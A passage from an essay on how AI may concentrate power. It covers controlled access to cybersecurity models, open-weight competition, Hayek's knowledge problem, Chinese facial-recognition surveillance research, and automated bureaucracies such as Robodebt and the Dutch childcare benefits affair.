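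The lower tier is easier to join. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a startup founder who looks for security flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. It took him about two hours with GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. But he spent about $5,000 to find several such flaws, and he thought OpenAI had recently made the programme less useful for this work.

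Security professionals also complain that attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models while defenders face restrictions. OpenAI says thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, and that it wants to include independent researchers and open-source maintainers. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support participants who protect critical infrastructure.

Giving everyone the same abilities at once would be more equal, but it could do the most harm to organisations that take months to install repairs. Giving a few early access can protect everyone else if those few repair software that everyone uses. The case for early access gets weaker once they have made those repairs, or if they protect only themselves. OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. It has given access to NATO, ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry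 uses Daybreak too. A government that OpenAI turned down might have no alternative except a rival developer.

### Infrastructural power and how governments respond

The sociologist Michael Mann used the term "infrastructural power" in 1984 for a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory, for example by registering property and collecting taxes. Recent work in international relations applies it to companies that control the technical foundations of AI and can therefore decide who uses it and on what terms. These companies can affect a country's plans without giving its government orders. If Nvidia sells its scarce chips to other buyers, a ministry may have to delay its new data centre by a year.

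Structural power, an idea from the political economist Susan Strange, is the ability to shape the conditions in which others act. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, uses it to explain how a country can adopt AI widely without controlling the money, computing power or standards behind it, with Spain and Chile as illustrations. Herrera argues that a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need it in order to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. The article is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how dependent either country is.

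*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) compares technology billionaires to the chartered companies of early modern Europe. The best known of these, the English East India Company, had its own army and collected taxes in Bengal. AI companies are much weaker. They need governments to approve their power lines and enforce their contracts. Since 2022 the US government has also restricted the chips that Nvidia can sell to China, costing the company billions of dollars in sales. Control of models, chips and data centres may therefore give companies more power over foreign governments than over their own.

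Governments have tried several ways to reduce their dependence on foreign companies. China develops its own chips and models, and sells cloud services abroad. The European Union has few leading AI companies but a large market, so it requires foreign companies that sell there to follow its rules. The United Arab Emirates offers money and cheap energy in return for American chips, and has agreed to follow American security standards. Deals like this make the leading AI companies partners in government policy, and governments may become less willing to weaken those companies.

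A country that uses a local supplier can also remain dependent on foreign companies for other parts of the supply chain. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced an AI service for Germany's public sector. An SAP subsidiary would host the service in Germany, using OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud technology. Mistral, a French company, trains its own models but planned its new data centre around Nvidia's chips. These arrangements still reduce some risks. France could keep using Mistral's existing models if American developers withdrew theirs, although it would struggle to replace the chips.

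### Does competition spread power?

The strongest evidence against concentration is that open-weight models keep catching up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. A company that loses access to a closed model could probably find an open one of similar overall ability a few months later. It could run the open model itself or choose between competing hosts, and the model's developer could not practically cut it off.

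The same lag limits how long OpenAI's restrictions on Astra can protect anyone. If an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities appears in four months, defenders have about four months to make repairs. They might have longer, because open models could be further behind in hacking than in general.

A four-month lag between open models and the best closed ones hardly matters to a museum writing exhibit labels, but it can matter a great deal to a company whose rivals already have the newest model. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, an open model that is always four months behind can only handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can. Developers of open models also need chips, and Reflection rents some of its chips from a competitor. People can keep using a published model indefinitely, but they depend on its developer to pay for the next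 one.

Prices have also fallen quickly. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a job that costs $5,000 today would cost $100 in a year. This suggests that suppliers can't charge whatever they like, at least for older abilities. But customers can still end up paying more. If the price falls to a tenth and an office uses twenty times as much AI, its bill doubles. And a translation agency whose rivals use the best models can't wait a year for those models to get cheaper.

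The lead among developers changes often too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point between March 2024 and March 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. On Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September 2026, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both by the end of the month. Customers can also leave quickly. Tunguz wrote that Grok's popularity had collapsed in early 2026.

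Changes in which company leads the market may do little to spread power. Suppose five companies take turns leading, and each year the leader has 60% of customers and the others have 10% each. Over five years, each company averages 20%, an even split, but in any one year most customers depend on a single supplier. Customers still benefit from the turnover, because a leader that treats them badly is likely to lose them sooner, but people outside the five companies gain no say in what those companies do.

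So far, the lead in models has mostly moved between the companies on AI Now's 2025 list. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are an important exception, because they are newcomers and have published many of their models for others to run. A company can also lose the lead and keep its power. After Grok lost its users, SpaceX still had data centres that other developers wanted. Clubic reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

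The leading hardware company has also changed over time, though much more slowly. IBM dominated computing in the 1960s, Intel dominated processors by the 1990s, and Nvidia now dominates chips for AI. The move from mainframes to personal computers spread power because millions of people could afford a machine and choose what to run on it. Open-weight models small enough for a laptop could also spread power. But the strongest models still need a data centre, so a newcomer that wants to overtake the leaders will have to build one or rent from a company that may be a rival.

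## How AI changes what a central authority can know and do

A government or company can own many computers and still know too little to run everything from the centre. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this objection to central planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Socialist economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could ever have enough information. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Much of this knowledge is out of date within hours, and people can't put all of it into words.

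Markets use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and a canning factory on another continent uses less tin even though nobody there has heard of the flood.

Hayek was writing about efficiency, but the limit he described on what a central authority can know also protects people from that authority. A ruler or employer who can't know enough to decide everything has to leave some decisions, and some power, to the people on the spot. Weizenbaum thought computers had already helped banks and armed forces get round this limit, and AI might remove much more of it.

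### When a manager's knowledge becomes data

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could make it efficient to move both decisions and ownership to the centre. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. All three can do work that raises profits, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this work in advance, so they bargain over the profits afterwards. How hard a manager works therefore depends partly on how well she could do without the chain, which depends on who owns assets such as the ovens.

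If a baker's knowledge can't leave her head, she should own the ovens. She could then carry on alone if bargaining with the chain failed, so she can expect a good share of what her knowledge earns. If the chain owned the ovens, she couldn't carry on alone and would have less reason to learn. The chain would gain nothing, because the ovens are no use to it without someone who knows what to bake.

AI changes the result if it can extract her knowledge from sales records and from recordings of how good managers work. Headquarters can then own the knowledge as well as the ovens, and can run the cafés together, for example by moving stock between them. In the model, central ownership produces more in total whenever

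λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get by working alone. If α is one fifth, central ownership is sure to be better when λ is greater than 1.6.

AI can also favour the centre simply by reading faster. With N cafés, of which headquarters can follow only K closely, the condition becomes

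λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If α is still a fifth, a headquarters that can follow 20 of 100 cafés needs coordination to make the managers' effort about 6 times as valuable. If AI lets it follow 80, coordination only needs to make their effort about 1.5 times as valuable.

The model makes some strong assumptions, including that the parties choose whichever form of ownership produces the most in total. In a real company, the most powerful people may choose whatever suits them. The model also assumes that each manager can make a deal with headquarters but not with other managers, which rules out cooperatives. Yet the owners of thousands of American hardware shops trade under the Ace name and jointly own the company that supplies them, while still running their own businesses. Café owners could share an AI forecasting system in the same way and keep ownership of their ovens.

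Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. An independent café owner with a chatbot can get pricing advice that once only a chain's head office could afford. They list other reasons for some decisions to stay local, such as rare situations on which AI has little data, laws that require a human to decide, and slow communication, which forces rovers on Mars to act on their own. But they are considering AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and they expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves.

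Their evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Mergers and cheap imports probably explain some of this growth, and most of it came before the kind of AI in the model existed.

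Hayek was concerned with knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics", a phrase Acemoglu (2023) quotes in asking what AI changes. If Hayek was right, even a very powerful language model couldn't make full use of such knowledge. But Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed when there are companies, such as Google and Microsoft, whose business is centralising it. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) compares OpenAI to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, and this was roughly as much investment per employee as Gosplan directed in 1975. Even when companies compete, a few people inside each one can still make the decisions.

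### Harari's argument about dictatorships

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument about governments in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 essay in The Atlantic. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. He thought this helped explain why the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States, since nobody in the twentieth century could process so much information quickly enough. AI can process it, and often improves with more data, so centralization might become an advantage. For example, a government that ordered all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records could get far ahead in genetics.

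Democracies can also get such data by asking for it. About 500,000 people volunteered for UK Biobank, a store of genetic and medical data that researchers around the world use. Requiring people to contribute would produce a larger and more representative sample, but Harari's example doesn't show that the extra data would be worth much.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) explains why faster computers might not be enough to plan an economy. It treats planning as a search for the best mix of products, given limited labour, materials and machines. With standard methods, the amount of computation grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. If a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, a problem with a thousand times as many would take it about a thousand years. The number of variables grows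 so quickly because a planner must treat bread in Omsk on Monday and bread in Minsk on Friday as different products.

However, a good plan is much easier to find than the best one, and Walmart manages with a good one. Shalizi's political objection is harder to answer. People disagree about what an economy should produce and for whom, and no amount of computing will settle that. Someone has to choose the plan's aims, and whoever does has enormous power over everyone else.

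Neither objection would worry a dictator who mainly wants to stay in office. He doesn't need the best possible plan, and he can choose the aims himself. His more serious problem is that people lie to him. *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make this worse. In a democracy, elections and open criticism tell leaders about their mistakes. An autocrat who punishes critics loses this information, and a system trained on what remains will repeat the distortions. He may also trust the answer more because it came from a machine.

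China's Great Leap Forward shows how badly false reports can mislead a government. In 1958, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government claimed about 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was nearer 200 million. It took grain from villages based on these reports, and a computer using the same figures would have recommended doing the same. Tens of millions of people starved in the famine that followed.

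Technology can let a central authority check some facts without relying on local officials. Greenstone and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when China automated its air pollution monitors, which local officials had been able to tamper with. The reported concentration of one kind of particle immediately rose by 35%. The government and the public learned how dirty the air really was, and people began searching online more often for masks and air filters.

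Opinions are harder to measure than air pollution, and an autocrat can be much more certain of where his citizens go than of what they think of him. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested AI censorship with data from China and found that it became less accurate as earlier repression reduced the honest speech available to train it. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people were more likely to say what they really thought. Adding data from freer countries made the censorship more accurate.

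Any central authority that works from a summary can also miss whatever the summary leaves out. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models to prices and government statistics, all of which simplify a complicated world. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. AI models tend to be least accurate about situations that were rare in their training data, as crises usually are. Newer AI agents can search for current information instead of relying on old text, but they can't find what people are afraid to write down.

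### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government can keep control without knowing what people think if its police can find those who act on their views. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition has helped the Chinese government keep control in this way, and how the police contracts affected the companies that won them.

Researchers took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. They then matched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition systems. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

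Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture, usually a city and the surrounding countryside, with itself over time, adjusting for national trends. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it.

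Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a local slump that angered workers and worried the police. The study therefore used weather to predict unrest, because nobody controls the weather and it can affect whether people take to the streets. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have some too. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, such as thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. When the study used only the unrest that these predicted, the estimated effect on police purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. This figure depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data. The median over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to the original 0.2.

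Police also bought more surveillance cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Over time, that leaves fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order.

It is harder to tell whether the systems prevented later protests, because police buy them where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually goes with more unrest had less effect where police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, for example from 12 extra protests to about 9. Where police had also bought more cameras, the weather's effect fell by half or more, but cameras alone made no difference.

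This is the weakest part of the study because police purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random. A prefecture that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have recruited informers or paid protesters to go home. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result doesn't just reflect modern, well-run places having fewer protests. Past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders didn't explain it either. The unrest figures also come from news articles, and surveillance might stop people from talking to reporters as well as from protesting. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors mostly leave news of local unrest alone, and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar.

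The contracts also helped the suppliers. The study followed firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The police had paid the firms and possibly given them access to huge amounts of police data, which the firms could use to improve products for other customers. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

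Firms that won their first contract from another public body in a prefecture with similar unrest gained much less. The difference was about 10 products, but in one version of the analysis, adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced it to 4, which was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues consider this adjustment arguably too strict, since a valuable contract is one way police work could help a firm. They also note that they counted new products, which are generally not major inventions.

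### How protest and innovation form a loop

If surveillance systems only reduced protest, police would eventually buy fewer of them. A city with 20 protests might buy a system that prevents 5, and then have less reason to buy another. But the purchases also help suppliers improve their products, which can keep police buying. If the firm uses the city's money and data to build a system that prevents 10 of the 20 protests, the police have a reason to upgrade. The better system leaves the government more secure, so it can go on paying for surveillance, which helps the firms improve their products again. The firms also earn money for research by selling to shops and foreign governments.

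In this loop, the ruler funds innovation out of a desire for control, whereas economists have usually expected autocracy to hold innovation back, partly because inventors fear that the ruler will seize whatever they build. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the same loop may have operated in aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemicals in imperial Germany. Neither regime survived, so such a loop can support an autocracy for decades without making it permanent.

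The study has evidence for each half of the loop but not for the whole loop, because it doesn't test whether the software that firms developed after their police contracts prevented more protests than the software they had sold before. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI isn't the main source of China's political stability, and that repression isn't the main reason for its AI industry's success.

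### Exports and later evidence

Facial recognition may also help autocrats abroad. Facial recognition firms with police contracts from prefectures with unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those with contracts from other public bodies. This is a large effect because very few of these firms exported anything.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. But a government already becoming more repressive would have had a reason to buy surveillance systems, so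 the imports may be a symptom of the decline more than a cause.

The protest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, and events since then suggest that surveillance has limits. In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily watched cities protested against Covid restrictions. Police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to trace protesters, and the protests soon stopped. But surveillance hadn't prevented them, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests may not have been the only reason, since the restrictions were also failing to contain the virus.

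The research group Freedom House counted about 45% more protests in China in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Many were by workers who hadn't been paid or by people whose new homes were unfinished. The increase shows that a bad economy can easily outweigh an effect of the size the earlier study found. It doesn't contradict that study, because the number of protests might have risen even more without facial recognition.

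Language models could let police act before a protest starts by analyzing what millions of people write, whereas facial recognition identifies people only once they are there. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's promoters claimed that it sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. This is evidence of interest in such tools, but it doesn't show that they work.

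### Can citizens use the same tools?

Digital technology has often helped protesters too. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011 and found that a 10% increase in the number of VK users in a city raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK, a Russian social network, seems to have helped mainly by making protests easier to organise, and much less by spreading criticism of the government.

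Citizens have also tried to use AI to scrutinize officials. In 2020, when police in Portland, Oregon, were covering their names at protests, a local programmer, Christopher Howell, began building a facial recognition tool to identify them. He had to gather photographs of officers himself, whereas police forces can search official databases of millions of faces. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie to look for suspicious expense claims by members of congress, and some politicians repaid the money. Rosie worked because Brazilian law had already made the claims public.

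Governments can also act on what they learn more directly than citizens can. Police who identify a protester can arrest him the same day, but a journalist who identifies a corrupt official needs an editor to publish the story and prosecutors or voters to respond. So cheaper AI helps citizens less in a country where officials can ignore what citizens find. Established democracies may therefore be at less risk, as with oil money. But a government that gets AI before its country has independent courts and a free press can use it against the people trying to build them.

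How well courts can protect people from police use of facial recognition depends on whether the police have to obey their rulings. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to find him, and a court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, but Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before and had no intention of complying.

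In Britain, the campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition cameras that had scanned his face in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had used them unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force stopped using the technology, rewrote its rules and resumed using it in 2022.

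## What happens when software applies the rules

Software can remove nearly all the discretion that the Court of Appeal objected to in South Wales, because a conventional program treats every case the same way unless its designers wrote in an exception. This protects people from prejudiced officials, but it also removes officials who could bend a bad rule or tell their superiors that the rule wasn't working.

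### From the counter to the computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over decisions about individual citizens in the Netherlands. Before the mid-1960s, officials at the student grants department decided who deserved a grant and how large it should be. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

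In what Bovens and Zouridis call a street-level bureaucracy, officials have a lot of power over applicants, and an applicant's chances depend on which official handles the case.

In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer guides them. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, since a computer could print a decision only if the reasons fitted a fixed category. By the early 1980s, student grant officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. Power moved from officials to managers and the people who wrote the detailed rules. Students no longer had to fear an official's prejudices, but those with unusual circumstances lost the person who might have made allowances.

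In a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data and nobody handles routine cases. The remaining staff design the systems, manage them, or deal with questions and objections. Designers gain power because they have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a law, the error affects every case rather than only those one official handles. Parliament therefore loses some control over what its laws mean in practice, even though the software follows its instructions exactly.

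Dutch traffic fines changed in a similar way. A police officer could once let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. In 1990, the government moved most of these offences out of criminal law and introduced fixed fines, which a computer could issue from a camera's photograph, and a missing sign no longer made any difference. At first, the agency that collected the fines didn't print its telephone number on them.

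Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns. They think this has made decisions faster and fairer in many respects. But both systems had grown over many years, and even the agencies' own IT experts could no longer separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, which makes the rules hard to change.

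Officials may keep more discretion than this account suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar's finding that computers hid discretion instead of removing it. They also note that officials can still influence a decision through what they type in. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023), a survey of 549 Dutch inspectors, found that automation made inspectors feel they had less discretion. It also made them both stricter about the law and more accommodating, but this perceived loss of discretion explained neither change. *Digital discretion*, a review of earlier studies, suggests that computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional judgement and relationships with the public.

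### The 600-dollar supplement

Old software can also limit the laws a legislature can pass. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses across the United States, Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July. State benefits averaged a little under $400 a week, so the supplement brought the average total close to the average wage. Democrats had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages instead. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped negotiate the supplement, said the Labor Department had told them the states' ageing computer systems couldn't do it.

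The states already used past wages to calculate ordinary benefits, so they had most of the information. But each state had its own system and formula, and some of the software was decades old. Programmers would have had to change every system while millions of people a week were filing new claims.

Suppose a dishwasher earned $400 a week and qualifies for a state benefit of $200. With the $600 supplement she gets $800, twice her old wage. An engineer who earned $1,600 and qualifies for the state maximum of $500 gets $1,100, about 69% of his old wage. If Congress had topped up benefits to 80% of past wages, she would have received $320 and he $1,280. Ganong, Noel and Vavra estimated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (2020) that 76% of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned in wages.

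The software's limits therefore helped low-paid workers, which shows that rigid rules don't always favour the powerful. But those limits were only part of the reason for the flat sum. Some Republican senators tried to cap each worker's total benefits at their previous wage, but their amendment failed on a 48–48 vote. Many senators evidently preferred a generous flat payment to a delay.

In July, Senate Republicans proposed a smaller flat supplement for two months, followed by a benefit worth 70% of past wages. The National Association of State Workforce Agencies told Congress that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks, or longer, to make the change. The $600 supplement ran out without a replacement, and in December Congress chose another flat sum of $300. The states could eventually have paid a percentage, so their software would have delayed that option without permanently ruling it out.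 But the first supplement lasted only four months, and an option that takes five months to program is of little use in an emergency.

### Robodebt

In 2016, Australia's government automated the search for people it had overpaid in benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year.

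Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, and the government would demand money back. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from an employer she had left years earlier.

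Automation made the error much larger because it removed most of the human checking. Officials had been doing about 20,000 such reviews a year, and the new system could start that many in a week. Opaque AI was not the cause, since the arithmetic was simple enough to do on paper.

The government had several chances to correct the rule, but kept it by correcting debts one person at a time. Lawyers in its own social services department advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled against such debts. The government didn't appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people with the same problem had no precedent to cite. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, which removed the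 need for a ruling.

A second challenger, Deanna Amato, got a ruling in November 2019, when the government accepted in court that her debt was invalid. That month it also stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. The next year it promised to refund A$721 million. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

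### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the cost often had to return the entire benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and lacked a receipt for €200 could owe the full €10,000. From 2013, a computer model helped choose which applications officials should check, and it treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk.

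Hartzog and Silbey (2025) give the software too much of the blame when they cite this in *How AI Destroys Institutions* as a case of AI falsely accusing 30,000 parents. People designed the model and investigated the parents it selected. The all-or-nothing rule was the tax office's strict reading of the law, and judges at the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it for years. Officials and judges had discretion that could have prevented much of the harm, but they chose not to use it.

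Corrections were slow here too. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, warned in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. Parliament added a hardship clause to the law in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many waited years for full compensation.

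Linked systems can make mistakes like these harder to undo. The Dutch tax office sends its income figures to other agencies, which use them to decide on benefits. Zouridis and colleagues found that some agencies' systems couldn't delete a mistaken decision, so staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong. A citizen who wins an appeal may still have to persuade other agencies to read the note.

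### When nobody can break the law

People have sometimes changed bad laws by disobeying them, but this might become impossible if software enforced every law perfectly. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that Americans could hardly have decided to legalise cannabis or same-sex relationships if nobody had been able to try either.

AI can bring enforcement closer to perfect by making punishment more certain. Lazar points out that this can deter people as effectively as making punishment harsher. A €200 fine costs speeding drivers €10 on average if police catch one in twenty, and €200 if cameras catch them all. Software can also enforce a rule by making it impossible to break, as when a copying program blocks attempts to copy a protected film. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this technological management.

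The segregation of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, is a good test of how certain punishment and outright prevention would each affect a bad law. In 1955, police arrested Claudette Colvin and Rosa Parks for refusing to give up their seats to white passengers. Certain punishment would not have defeated that protest, since the arrests made the injustice public and helped start a boycott that lasted over a year. But if the bus doors had opened only for passengers who had booked a seat in the section for their race, Parks could not have sat in the wrong place, and there would have been no arrest to protest against. Black passengers could still have boycotted the buses or sued the city. Colvin and three other women did sue, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1956.

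Punishing every offence does more damage when people break a law in secret. Gay men in England often lived quietly together while sex between men was a crime. If police had detected every offence, many who later argued for reform would have been in prison or too frightened to speak.

Perfect enforcement of a good law could have greatly helped Black Americans in the same period. The US constitution had banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but officials in the South evaded the ban for almost a century. For example, registrars had discretion over literacy tests, so they could pass a white applicant and fail a Black applicant who gave the same answer. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal government suspended the tests in much of the South and sent examiners to places that resisted. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black people registered to vote rose from about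 7% to about 60% in two years.

People can use loose enforcement to fight an unjust law or to keep an injustice going, and those with more power are usually better placed to take advantage of it. The case for leaving some room for disobedience is that legislators don't know in advance which laws will turn out to be bad. That case is much stronger for laws about how adults live than for laws against drink-driving, where each undetected offence puts other people at risk.

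Strict enforcement can also speed up reform if it annoys enough voters. Arizona put speed cameras on its highways in 2008 and switched them off in 2010 after widespread opposition. A small or unpopular minority can't count on the same response, because most voters aren't affected by the laws that harm it.

### Do AI systems destroy institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey make a much broader argument about courts, universities, the press and democracy. They claim that these institutions survive because they can change their rules without losing public trust, and that AI used exactly as its designers intended will destroy this ability. They give three reasons:

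1. AI weakens expertise, as staff lose skills and train fewer successors.
2. AI cuts short decisions. It hides moral choices inside software and removes the moments when someone might object.
3. AI isolates people. Colleagues who turn to a machine get less practice at handling disagreement, and have less reason to trust one another.

In one of Hartzog and Silbey's examples, the US tax authority tells a man he owes $100,000 because its AI system produced that figure. Nobody can explain how the system reached it, so he can't dispute it or tell whether the authority would treat his neighbour the same way. He and the officials also lose the chance to discover that the rule behind the figure is bad, which is why Hartzog and Silbey think automatic enforcement makes institutions rigid.

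They also argue that AI can't show moral courage. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer system's warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. Officials in the Dutch grants office had less dramatic reasons for overriding a rule, but an organisation that automates their jobs also loses the people who could override it.

Hartzog and Silbey's account of how AI could do harm is much stronger than their case that harm is inevitable. An agency can require reasons for every decision or let staff overrule the system. Hartzog and Silbey also offer no measurements showing that institutions that use more AI adapt more slowly. Andrew Perlman objects, in a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, that they compare AI with idealized courts and universities. Real ones are often slow, biased or closed to people without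 money. The Dutch affair supports his objection, since human judges applied a harsh rule for years. But Robodebt supports Hartzog and Silbey, because staff used to check the discrepancies that the new system turned into debts.

### Seven threats to democratic government

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, describe government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, complaints and information, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. The draft names seven threats to this loop:

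1. *Belief homogenization*: people who rely on similar models start to describe problems in similar ways.
2. *Belief reinforcement*: chatbots that remember and flatter their users make people's existing beliefs harder to change.
3. *Congested bureaucracy*: AI produces comments, appeals and complaints faster than officials can deal with them.
4. *Epistemic flood*: plausible material becomes much cheaper to produce than to check.
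5. *Unauditable authority*: citizens and regulators can't find out how an AI system reached a decision.
6. *Normative centralization*: a government that buys a model also gets the values its developer gave it.
7. *Power concentration*: institutions come to need citizens less and AI suppliers more.

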